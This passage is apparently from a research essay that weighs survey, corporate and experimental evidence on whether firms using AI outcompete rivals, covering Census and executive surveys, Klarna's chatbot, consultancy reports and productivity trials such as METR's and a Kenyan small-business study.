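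In 66 per cent of the firms that use AI, it only helps employees with work they still do. Writing and editing are by far the most common purposes among users of generative AI, at 85 per cent. Tabarrok (2026) analysed the same data in *AI and Employment* and found that about a tenth of adopters say AI has taken over a task an employee used to do. Of those, 71 per cent say it did so for only a small number of tasks.

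By Tabarrok's figures, the share of firms replacing employees' tasks with AI that had handed over many tasks rose from 2.4 per cent in the first survey to 7.1 per cent two years later. If a fifth of firms use AI, a tenth of those have replaced tasks with it, and 7.1 per cent of those have replaced many, then between one and two firms in a thousand have handed many tasks to AI, or only about 160 of the 117,000 respondents. These are the firms in the survey most like the AI-reliant firms in the competitive argument.

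Adopting AI has also changed little about how firms operate. Tabarrok reports that 64 per cent of adopters changed nothing about the business to use AI, while 15 per cent trained existing staff and another 15 per cent built new workflows. Only 2 per cent of firms said that AI had reduced their employment, and 2.3 per cent said that it had increased it. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* reports that 32 per cent of British workers used AI for their job, but only 6 per cent of those, or about 2 per cent of the workforce, used it for all or most of their work.

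None of this measures delegation directly, because software that sends routine replies itself and leaves the difficult ones to a clerk also augments the clerk's work. McKinsey's August 2026 survey comes closer because it covered AI agents. It found that 40 per cent of large organisations and 22 per cent of smaller ones were scaling them, though some of these organisations may still require a person to approve what the agents do. Large organisations also have more money and specialist staff to set up agents, so their higher rate does not suggest that agents made them large.

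### Breadth of use and commercial performance

One Census result does look like evidence that AI gives firms an advantage. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a robust positive correlation between a firm's commercial performance and the breadth of its AI use, measured by the number of business functions using AI, the number of worker tasks using it, or the operational investment made for it. Firms that used AI in more functions or invested more also reported job cuts due to AI more often. The number of worker tasks had no significant link with job cuts once the regressions accounted for the other two measures. A defender of the competitive argument would expect the firms that rely on AI most to do better and need fewer people, as they appear to here.

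But the same correlation could appear even if AI had no effect on performance, because firms that are already doing well may be more likely to adopt it. They can afford new software and have time to experiment with it. A manager in an optimistic mood may also overstate both the firm's performance and its use of AI on the same form. Regressions can adjust for factors recorded in the survey, such as size and industry, but not for management quality if nobody has measured it.

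It would help to know whether firms used AI broadly before they performed well. The Census survey is badly suited to showing this, because the Bureau draws a new sample every year and sends each firm only four or five questionnaires. Researchers would have to link the answers to tax or payroll records that cover a longer period.

### What executives report in *Firm Data on AI*

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives what AI had done to their firms. They put the same questions in four existing surveys, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the German Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Most respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. In the American and British panels, staff call recruits to confirm their identities, and nobody is paid to take part. The researchers consider this a strength because paid online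 surveys of executives can attract impostors, who by one estimate made up as much as 80 per cent of participants.

They also found that sales and employment in the American and British panels had closely followed official national statistics for about ten years. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, though firms with typical sales growth could still be unusually interested in AI.

Adoption was highest in the United States, at 78 per cent, and lowest in Australia, at 59 per cent. Text generation was the most common use (41 per cent of firms), and only 9 per cent used robotics. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week; 28 per cent did not use it at all, and only 7 per cent used it for more than five hours. Executives who use AI this little are not letting it run the company, although software elsewhere in the firm could be making decisions they never see.

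The reported effects were small. More than 90 per cent of executives saw no effect of AI on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent saw none on productivity, which the survey defines as sales per employee. (The abstract of Yotzov and colleagues' first version, from February 2026, gives the share reporting no effect as "over 80%"; the March revision gives it as nine in ten.) On average, executives reported almost no change in employment and a 0.29 per cent gain in productivity. These figures include firms that do not use AI, but even if every reported effect came from a firm that does, only about one in six of those firms would have noticed any change in productivity.

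This counts against the view that AI had already given most of its users an edge by the start of 2026. It is not decisive, because executives may overlook a 1 per cent gain when sales rise and fall by much more than that each year, and because AI systems were weaker for much of the three years. Executives elsewhere also report larger gains. The *AI Survey Appendix* to a survey of American finance chiefs by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond gives an average productivity gain from AI of 1.8 per cent in 2025 alone, with 3.0 per cent expected in 2026. The 2025 figure is about six times the gain in *Firm Data on AI*, in a third of the time. A few heavy investors may raise such averages, since the median firm in that sample planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, while the mean was $8.3 million.

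The British data in *Firm Data on AI* also give a strong hint of sorting. Firms that used AI were larger, paid better and were more productive than others, and their productivity had grown faster in 2025. But 89 per cent of executives in the same panel said that AI had not affected their firms' productivity. If they are even roughly right, most of the difference between users and other firms has a cause other than AI.

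### What executives expect

The same executives forecast much larger effects over the next three years. On average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American executives expected larger effects, with productivity up 2.3 per cent and employment down 1.2 per cent. British firms that foresaw cuts expected to make about two-thirds of them by hiring fewer people. American employees, when asked the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

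For selection, the spread of these forecasts matters more than the average, because if every firm gained 1.4 per cent, none would gain an advantage over the others. About 60 per cent of executives expected no effect on productivity, 25 per cent expected a gain of less than 5 per cent, and 12 per cent expected a larger one. If they are right, roughly one firm in eight will pull at least 5 per cent ahead of the majority in productivity in three years. That could lead some customers to switch firms, but it is small next to the nearly twofold productivity gap that Syverson found between plants that coexist. Larger and better-paying firms expected the biggest gains, so AI may mostly add to the lead of firms that are already ahead.

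Yotzov and colleagues show that the firms in their panels predict their own growth fairly well, though not precisely. When one firm expected to grow ten points faster than another over the coming year, it grew only about five points faster on average. Those were forecasts of ordinary sales and hiring. Forecasts about AI may be less reliable, because executives have much less experience with it.

Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the AI use that businesses expected in the Census survey with their actual use six months later. On average the two were within 2 percentage points of each other. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by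 14 per cent. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a while. By the end of 2025 the forecasts were close. Just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to use AI, and just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

Firms found it harder to predict what AI would achieve than to predict their use of it. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI between 2016 and 2018 with later changes in their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster where firms had wanted to expand their range of goods or services, but labour's contribution to output showed no statistically significant relative decline where they had wanted to automate labour. The data cover whole industries, so they may hide effects in individual firms, and they concern older kinds of AI. Still, firms' accurate forecasts of their AI use are not evidence that their forecasts of its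 benefits are accurate.

### Rising use and modest gains in Britain

The British government's latest survey of AI use and its results, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. The share using at least one AI technology doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 per cent, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Administration was the most common purpose, and only 14 per cent of businesses rated AI as highly or critically important to their work.

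Half of the adopters reported a rise in productivity, which they described as modest. This was a smaller share than in the first survey a year earlier. The share could have fallen without AI becoming less useful, because firms that adopt later may have less suitable work for it or may not have had time to learn how to use it. Adoption also doubled between the surveys, so half of the current adopters make up 16 per cent of all businesses, the same share that used AI at all in the first survey. The number of firms reporting a gain therefore cannot have fallen by much, if at all.

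The contrast with *Firm Data on AI*, where at most about one user in six reported any effect on productivity, probably comes from what people take productivity to mean. An employee who finishes a report in half the time is more productive in the everyday sense, but the firm's sales per employee don't rise unless the saved time leads to more sales or a smaller staff. Similarly, 64 per cent of adopters in the British survey saw no immediate effect on costs, while 24 per cent reported lower costs and 9 per cent reported higher ones. Market selection can favour firms that use AI only if the gains reach their costs, prices or sales, because customers will not notice other gains.

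Ingham reports that 65 per cent of businesses that had not adopted AI cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. If rivals with AI were taking their customers, many of these firms should have found a business case easy to make. This is only weak evidence against a competitive threat, because firms can lose customers without knowing why.

### Whether a survey could detect selection

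On the first of the five tests, the surveys show that similar firms differ. In the Census supplement, only 50 to 60 per cent of even the very large American firms in information, professional services and finance reported using AI, so many companies have rivals of similar size that made the opposite choice. This is a difference in adoption, though, and the published rates do not show whether the same firms go without AI from one year to the next.

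The tests about who gains business are much harder to apply. The Census questions on AI and those in *Firm Data on AI* do not cover whether a firm has won customers from a rival, or lost them to one, because of AI. A survey of current businesses also leaves out firms that have closed, so it would not show whether many firms had failed without AI or after relying on it too much.

The British panel could eventually provide better evidence. Yotzov and colleagues have matched it to company accounts and plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year. After several years, they could compare the sales of firms that used AI in 2025 with those of similar firms that did not, and use the accounts to count closures in each group.

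## Company announcements and consultancy reports

Public debate about AI in business draws more on company announcements and consultancy reports than on representative surveys. Some of these suggest that a few leading companies are pulling ahead of the rest. The accounting and consultancy firm PwC, for example, says that 20 per cent of companies capture 74 per cent of the value AI creates, and repeats the figure in *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026). Other sources suggest that nearly every AI project fails. Both claims rest on narrower evidence than the headlines suggest.

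### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said these made up two-thirds of its customer service chats and equalled the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the announcement, published by FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Human Progress quotes the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as expecting $40 million in extra profit that year.

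Klarna has delegated this work to the chatbot, which answers customers without a person approving each reply. But the figures are Klarna's own and cover a single month. The figure of 700 is an estimate of how many jobs the chats equate to, not a count of people who left. If the chatbot received mostly simple questions, that would explain part of the fall in resolution time from 11 minutes to 2.

Klarna's claims about AI grew during 2024. Finextra reports that its workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 as people left, and that Siemiatkowski wanted to reach 2,000. The company stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reports that it also had an AI-generated likeness of Siemiatkowski present its results, which he said was meant to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Klarna was then preparing for its September 2025 public share sale in New York, so it had a reason to look advanced regardless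 of how much the chatbot saved.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again, so that customers could always reach a human. The change was smaller than many readers assumed when they took it as an admission that the AI had failed. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a test group who would log in remotely, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would replace "the few thousand human agents" at outside contractors. Thousands of people had therefore still been answering Klarna's customers, although Klarna did not count them as employees.

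CX Dive reports that the chatbot kept its two-thirds share of inquiries. Klarna also told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82 per cent and repeat problems had fallen by 25 per cent. The 2024 announcement also gave the 25 per cent figure, and its drop from 11 minutes to 2 is a fall of 82 per cent, so Klarna may have been repeating the first month's results a year later.

By July 2026 Klarna was moving towards using AI for routine requests and people for complex or sensitive ones (Wilson, 2026, *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap*). Klarna's history shows that a company can hand a large volume of simple decisions to software and keep doing so, but it provides no evidence that this won Klarna shoppers from other lenders. Siemiatkowski presented access to a human as important to the brand, which suggests that competition for customers can also push a firm to keep human staff.

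### "AI-first" policies at Shopify and Duolingo

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, published a memo that made AI use "a baseline expectation" for all staff. Teams had to show why AI could not do the work before they could hire. Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, declared that the company would be "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and a team could add staff only if it could not automate more of its work. Both companies said they would consider AI use in performance reviews.

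Shopify stood by its policy and kept recruiting. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, described a plan to hire 1,000 interns in a year, partly because young people use AI so readily. Shopify's revenue grew by about 30 per cent in 2025, but it had already grown by 26 per cent in 2024, before the memo. This pattern is consistent with sorting, in which firms that are already growing fast adopt AI.

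Duolingo's users objected loudly to the memo on social media. Within weeks von Ahn wrote that he did not expect AI to replace employees and that the company was hiring as fast as before. In August 2025 he told investors that the backlash had held growth in daily users to 40 per cent, near the bottom of the expected range. Duolingo kept using the technology, and had announced 148 new courses built with generative AI in the same week as the memo. If von Ahn's explanation is right, customers penalised the company slightly for its statements about AI but kept using the products it made with the technology.

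The memos record what two chief executives ordered, but staff may have done something different. A rule that makes managers justify every new job saves money whether or not AI can do the work, so lower costs under that rule would not show that the AI was useful.

### PwC's comparison of exposed companies

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) contains a much larger comparison. Between 2018 and 2025, turnover per employee rose by 33.5 per cent at the companies most exposed to AI and by 24.0 per cent at the least exposed. PwC describes this as 40 per cent higher productivity growth. The gap grew from 3.1 percentage points in 2022 to 9.5 in 2025, so most of it opened after generative AI became popular.

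PwC classes a company as exposed to AI based on its industry, whether or not the company uses AI. It scores each industry by how relevant AI is to the occupations in it, then gives every company its industry's score. An insurer that has banned AI still counts as exposed, and a mining company that relies heavily on AI does not. PwC is therefore comparing industries such as insurance and architecture with industries such as mining and waste treatment. Insurers can raise their turnover per employee just by charging higher premiums.

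PwC began with 144,524 companies that had revenue of at least $50 million and ended with 52,274. It dropped nearly 48,000 because they lacked sales or staff figures for the start or end of the period. It also leaves out companies that closed, although closures are among the most important things to count in a study of selection. PwC acknowledges that this omission creates a survivorship bias.

Business shifted towards the exposed group. Its headcount grew by 52 per cent, against 36 per cent in the least exposed group. Together with the productivity figures, this implies that its turnover roughly doubled while the least exposed group's rose by about two-thirds. This is not evidence that AI-reliant firms beat their rivals, because the comparison is between industries, such as insurance and mining, that do not compete for customers. The figures also do not suggest that exposed companies grew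 by doing without people.

The most dramatic figure in the report is the 163 per cent productivity growth of "superstar" companies. PwC calculated it by ranking the companies in the most exposed group by productivity growth and averaging the top fifth. The top fifth of any large group ranked this way will look impressive, even if the differences are due to chance. PwC's press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), gives the figure without mentioning the ranking. Mousicos (2026), in *Companies Most Exposed to AI Outpacing Others, Says Report*, then attributed the 163 per cent to the most exposed companies in general, whose growth was 33.5 per cent.

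### Reports of near-universal failure

The best-known pessimistic figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report says that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The press reported this as a failure rate for pilots, or trial projects, as in the headline of Estrada's *MIT report* (2025). According to Fortune (2025), investors took the figure as a judgement on AI as a whole and sold shares.

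The sample consisted of 52 interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of over 300 publicly announced AI projects. (The Fortune summary that beSpacific's *MIT report* quotes gives 150 interviews and 350 employees.) These sources do not include company accounts, and announced projects are not a random sample of all projects. The definition of success is also strict. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a passage in which 5 per cent of pilots are "extracting millions in value" and the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss, so a pilot that saved $50,000 would fit neither description.

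The figures behind the headline imply a lower failure rate. According to Rossman Partners' summary, *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60 per cent of organisations evaluated AI systems built for business use, 20 per cent ran a pilot and 5 per cent put one into regular use. If these are all percentages of the same group, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to regular use. Over 80 per cent ran trials of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and about 40 per cent adopted them, which is roughly half of those that ran trials.

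The 95 per cent figure also excludes much of the AI that people were using. Workers at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 per cent of companies paid for official ones, according to Fortune's (2025) coverage of the same study. Any time those workers saved would not count as a return on a company project. The systems in the study are also now well over a year old.

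Gartner, a research and advisory company, presented a newer figure of this kind at a conference for human resources managers in October 2026. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) presents it in the headline as the share of organisations that had met their productivity and savings goals. According to *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026), the actual finding is that 97 per cent cannot achieve the cost savings they want "through productivity alone". That 97 per cent would include a firm that hoped to save 20 per cent and saved 15, as well as one that met its target partly by dropping a supplier. Higher sales would not count, because the figure covers only cost savings.

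The announcement gives no sample for the 97 per cent figure, but it does for two neighbouring results, which came from surveys of 297 heads of human resources and 1,865 employees. A hasty reader could assume that the figure came from one of these surveys. Gartner's other results vary with the definition. *Businesses still battle to scale AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,303 people earlier in 2026, 22 per cent of organisations had successfully extended AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. TechInformed points out that one Gartner release on AI returns does not specify how large a return must be to count as positive.

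A less publicised Gartner survey bears more directly on delegation. *Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of organisations testing or using "autonomous" business technology had cut staff. The cuts were nearly as common among those with modest or negative returns as among those with high ones. If replacing people were the main source of advantage, the high-return group should have cut staff noticeably more often. However, the survey had only 350 respondents, who judged their own returns, and a firm can cut staff without letting AI make more decisions.

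Consultancies can use either picture to sell advice. PwC's report recommends investing in AI agents, and Gartner's suggests ways to turn saved time into growth. This commercial interest helps to explain why both companies publicise their most striking number, but it is not a reason to dismiss their data.

### Why firms adopt without proven gains

These reports suggest that returns are poor, but Gartner found that 38 per cent of companies were over budget on AI and 85 per cent planned to spend more the next year. Some may expect better systems to produce better results. Boards' expectations also help explain the spending. According to Gartner (2026), about three-quarters of board members expect AI to deliver productivity and cost savings, and 44 per cent of chief executives struggle to show investors and others a financial return.

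Managers can lose their jobs for failing to adapt to AI. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quotes Jeff Christian, an executive recruiter, who says some companies are replacing 20 to 30 per cent of their leadership teams because those executives cannot "make the jump into AI". Christian earns money when companies replace executives, so his figure may be too high. But a manager who believes it has good reason to start an AI project, even an unprofitable one. Peck also reports that a participant at a private dinner for human resources executives described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of the value it had brought.

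Firms also copy each other. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become more alike even when this does not make them more efficient. Like Alchian, they thought that uncertain managers copy organisations that seem successful. They added that large organisations choose from a small group of consultancies, which carry the same few organisational models from one client to the next. Pressure from those who control an organisation's money and its managers' shared training have a similar effect.

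Companies can benefit from appearing to use advanced AI, even when their claims are false. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about AI. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, which it could not do. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In June 2024 the SEC accused Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment company Joonko, of raising at least $21 million with false statements about its AI and its customers.

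The first two cases show that firms expected a reward for appearing to use AI, but they don't show that clients chose the firms for that reason. Joonko received money, but the SEC alleged that Raz had also invented customers and revenue, so the AI claims may have brought in only part of it. If investors pay for the appearance of AI, a firm can raise capital and grow without becoming more productive. Investment figures would then show money moving to AI-reliant firms, an error by investors that Blume and Easley's model allows for.

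### How fashion resembles competitive pressure

Suppose that half the firms in each of two industries adopt AI within two years. In the first industry, firms without AI lose a tenth of their sales until they adopt it. In the second, firms without AI lose nothing, but their directors keep asking why competitors have it. A survey of either industry would find rapid adoption, often soon after a close rival adopted, and managers who say they had to keep up. Managers in the second industry would be sincere, because the pressure on them is real, but it comes from their directors and would disappear if the directors lost interest.

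Fear of losing business to rivals that use AI is already common. *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey of 308 risk managers, auditors and executives, who ranked mistakes in AI strategy third among emerging risks. Gartner (2026) lists "AI-driven competitive displacement" among the top five risks in the same survey. Respondents could name a risk without having lost a customer to it.

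Low profits from AI do not show that it failed to cut a firm's costs, because rivals that have all adopted it may have passed the savings on to customers. Costs are more informative, because a saving remains even when price competition removes the profit from it. In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives from January 2026, cited in TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), 56 per cent had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI. For those firms, at least, fashion or hope explains adoption better than an advantage they had already gained.

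Late adopters can also help show whether firms are following fashion. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. At first, characteristics such as a city's size and immigrant population predicted whether it would adopt them. Later these characteristics predicted little, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities were by then adopting the rules because they were expected to. If firms with little work suited to AI begin to adopt it as readily as insurers and software companies, that too would suggest fashion. However, cheaper and more capable AI would also attract firms that once had no use for it.

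## Controlled experiments with workers and small businesses

Experiments can show how workers and businesses would have done without AI, which a company's announcements cannot. Researchers choose at random who gets to use AI, so any difference that follows is not explained by who would have chosen to adopt it. The best-known experiments found that AI made workers faster at particular tasks, and people often cite them as proof that AI gives businesses an advantage. Only a few trials have measured how whole businesses performed, and their findings are more mixed.

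### The early studies

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) assigned writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and the quality of their work was 18 per cent higher. The weakest writers gained most. Two weeks later, people who had tried ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to use it in their jobs.

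*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. The AI suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to send them. The company introduced the software to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. This is a form of difference-in-differences, which gives weaker evidence than random assignment. Agents with the software resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and novices resolved 34 per cent more. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but their work quality fell slightly.

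Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks, such as proposing a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced clearly better results. On another task, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong, consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to back. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A consultancy that used AI for everything would have gained on some projects and given clients bad advice on others.

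*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Kevin Cui and colleagues, is the usual citation for software. It pools three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI tool that completes lines of code finished 26 per cent more tasks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 46 per cent. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) note in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that other field trials have found no significant change.

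### Developers who were slower with AI

By contrast, a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Yet the developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, according to the summary that Willison quotes.

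The sample was small, with only sixteen developers, and they knew their projects so well that AI probably had less to add. But they misjudged their own speed, and workers and managers who tell surveys that AI saves them time could be making the same mistake.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Its February 2026 update reports that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 new recruits were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), puts the overall gain at 6 per cent, and the gain at 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

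METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped up such developers by early 2026, but its data are weak evidence of how much.

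### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Kenya that bears more directly on competition because it measured revenue and profit. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

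The researchers gave 322 of the owners, chosen at random, an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. It responded to each question with three to five suggestions, including reasons and instructions. The researchers had adapted it to Kenya, so it would suggest raising money from family or an informal savings group rather than from venture capitalists. The other 318 owners received business guides, which previous research had shown to have almost no effect. Offering help to both groups made it less likely that the owners with AI would report better results merely because someone had offered them help.

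On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on an index of revenue and profit over the next two months. But the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made owners whose businesses had been performing below the median do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those above the median may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because if the assistant had no effect, a loss this large would appear in fewer than one trial in a hundred, and a gain this large in about seven in a hundred. The researchers had registered the comparison between stronger and weaker businesses in advance, so they did not find the pattern by trying many ways of dividing the sample.

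Stronger and weaker owners asked about the same topics and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each. A program used to classify owners as stronger or weaker from their questions did no better than chance. The two groups differed in which advice they followed. Weaker owners were more likely to cut prices, offer discounts and buy advertising, which reduces profit unless enough new customers come. One stronger owner began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, so it is less certain than the experiment's results. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access".

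In the writing and customer support studies, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most, probably because they had a narrow task for which most of the AI's suggestions were usable. An owner who asks how to improve a business gets both good and bad ideas and has to tell them apart. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people on a set task. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), an experiment on self-study, people who were good at questioning the AI and checking its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse.

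The Kenyan result suggests how AI could widen the gap between firms that have the same tool. If two rival shops with monthly profits of $300 and $100 both got the assistant, and the effects matched those in Kenya, their profits would become $345 and $90. The stronger shop would then earn almost four times as much as the weaker one, up from three times. It would have more to spend on stock or a second branch, and the weaker shop would be closer to shutting down.

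That would be selection for good judgement, which AI would strengthen, rather than for AI use, because both shops use AI. Trials assign everyone in one group to use AI, but the gap could widen further when people choose for themselves. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* reports that in ordinary life use is concentrated among people with higher skills and incomes.

The losses in the trial by Otis and colleagues came from the owners' own choices. The study did not find that weaker businesses lost customers to stronger ones, and its participants worked in many trades across the country. It also followed them for too short a time to show which businesses would survive. The trial did not test delegation, since the AI advised and the owners decided. If anything, the result counts against firms handing over decisions to a system like GPT-4, because owners needed judgement to profit from its advice. A defender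 of the competitive argument can reply that a better system would make fewer bad suggestions, and an owner who accepted every suggestion might then beat one who stopped to choose.

### Startups that learned where to use AI

A more recent trial found much larger effects. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 startups in a programme for young companies. All of them received credits to pay for AI, access to leading models and technical training. A random half also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship, as the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard explains in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

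The companies that studied these examples found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group. Their demand for outside capital fell by 39.5 per cent, but their demand for staff did not change. If firms that use AI well need less capital, investment figures could understate their success.

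This is the strongest experimental evidence that wider use of AI can improve a firm's results. But the revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of companies, and the programme lasted only ten weeks. One company went from no revenue to $40,000 in that time. Many of the others also started from little or nothing, so a large ratio was easier to reach than it would be for an established business.

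All the companies had access to AI, so the difference between them was in what they knew about using it. A rival could close that gap by studying the same examples. The advantage would last only if reorganising a company is hard to copy, which is more plausible for a large firm with settled routines than for a startup. *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the study, reports that, unlike in Kenya, companies that had made more progress before the trial did not gain more from it.

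### Why a faster task may not make a stronger firm

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year, including $1 million on the time staff take to write reports, and AI cuts that time by 30 per cent. The later rows use made-up but plausible figures to show how the saving can shrink.

| What happens | Saving left | Share of total costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts the time spent on reports by 30% | $300,000 | 3% |
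| Checking and correcting the AI's work uses a third of the time saved | $200,000 | 2% |
| Staff keep half of the remaining time | $100,000 | 1% |
| The company pays $20,000 for the software | $80,000 | 0.8% |
| Rivals buy the same software and save as much | No advantage | 0% |

The first limit is the task's small share of costs. Even if AI wrote every report instantly and for free, the company could save no more than 10 per cent. American finance chiefs credited AI with an average gain of 1.8 per cent for 2025, which is closer to the figures in the table than to the 15 to 40 per cent found in task experiments.

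Other steps can also become the bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, rather than assigning the tools at random. Developers who had adopted all three generations saved 180 per cent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. People still had to review the code and prepare it for release. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not.

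Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. A low elasticity means that more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort on later steps, both starting at 1. Output is then

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both the code and the human effort doubles output.

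Workers may use some of the time saved to take breaks or work more carefully. Pay rules also affect how much the company saves. In a trial of an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), customer service workers were paid for each eligible chat, whether they handled it themselves or supervised the AI. Under this rule, faster work raises the worker's pay, but the company's wage cost per chat may not fall until it changes the rate.

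Some of the time saved also goes to work of little value. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly argues that the engineers who build OpenAI's coding agent would build less or build differently without AI, so the time needed to reproduce all their work by hand overstates the time AI saved.

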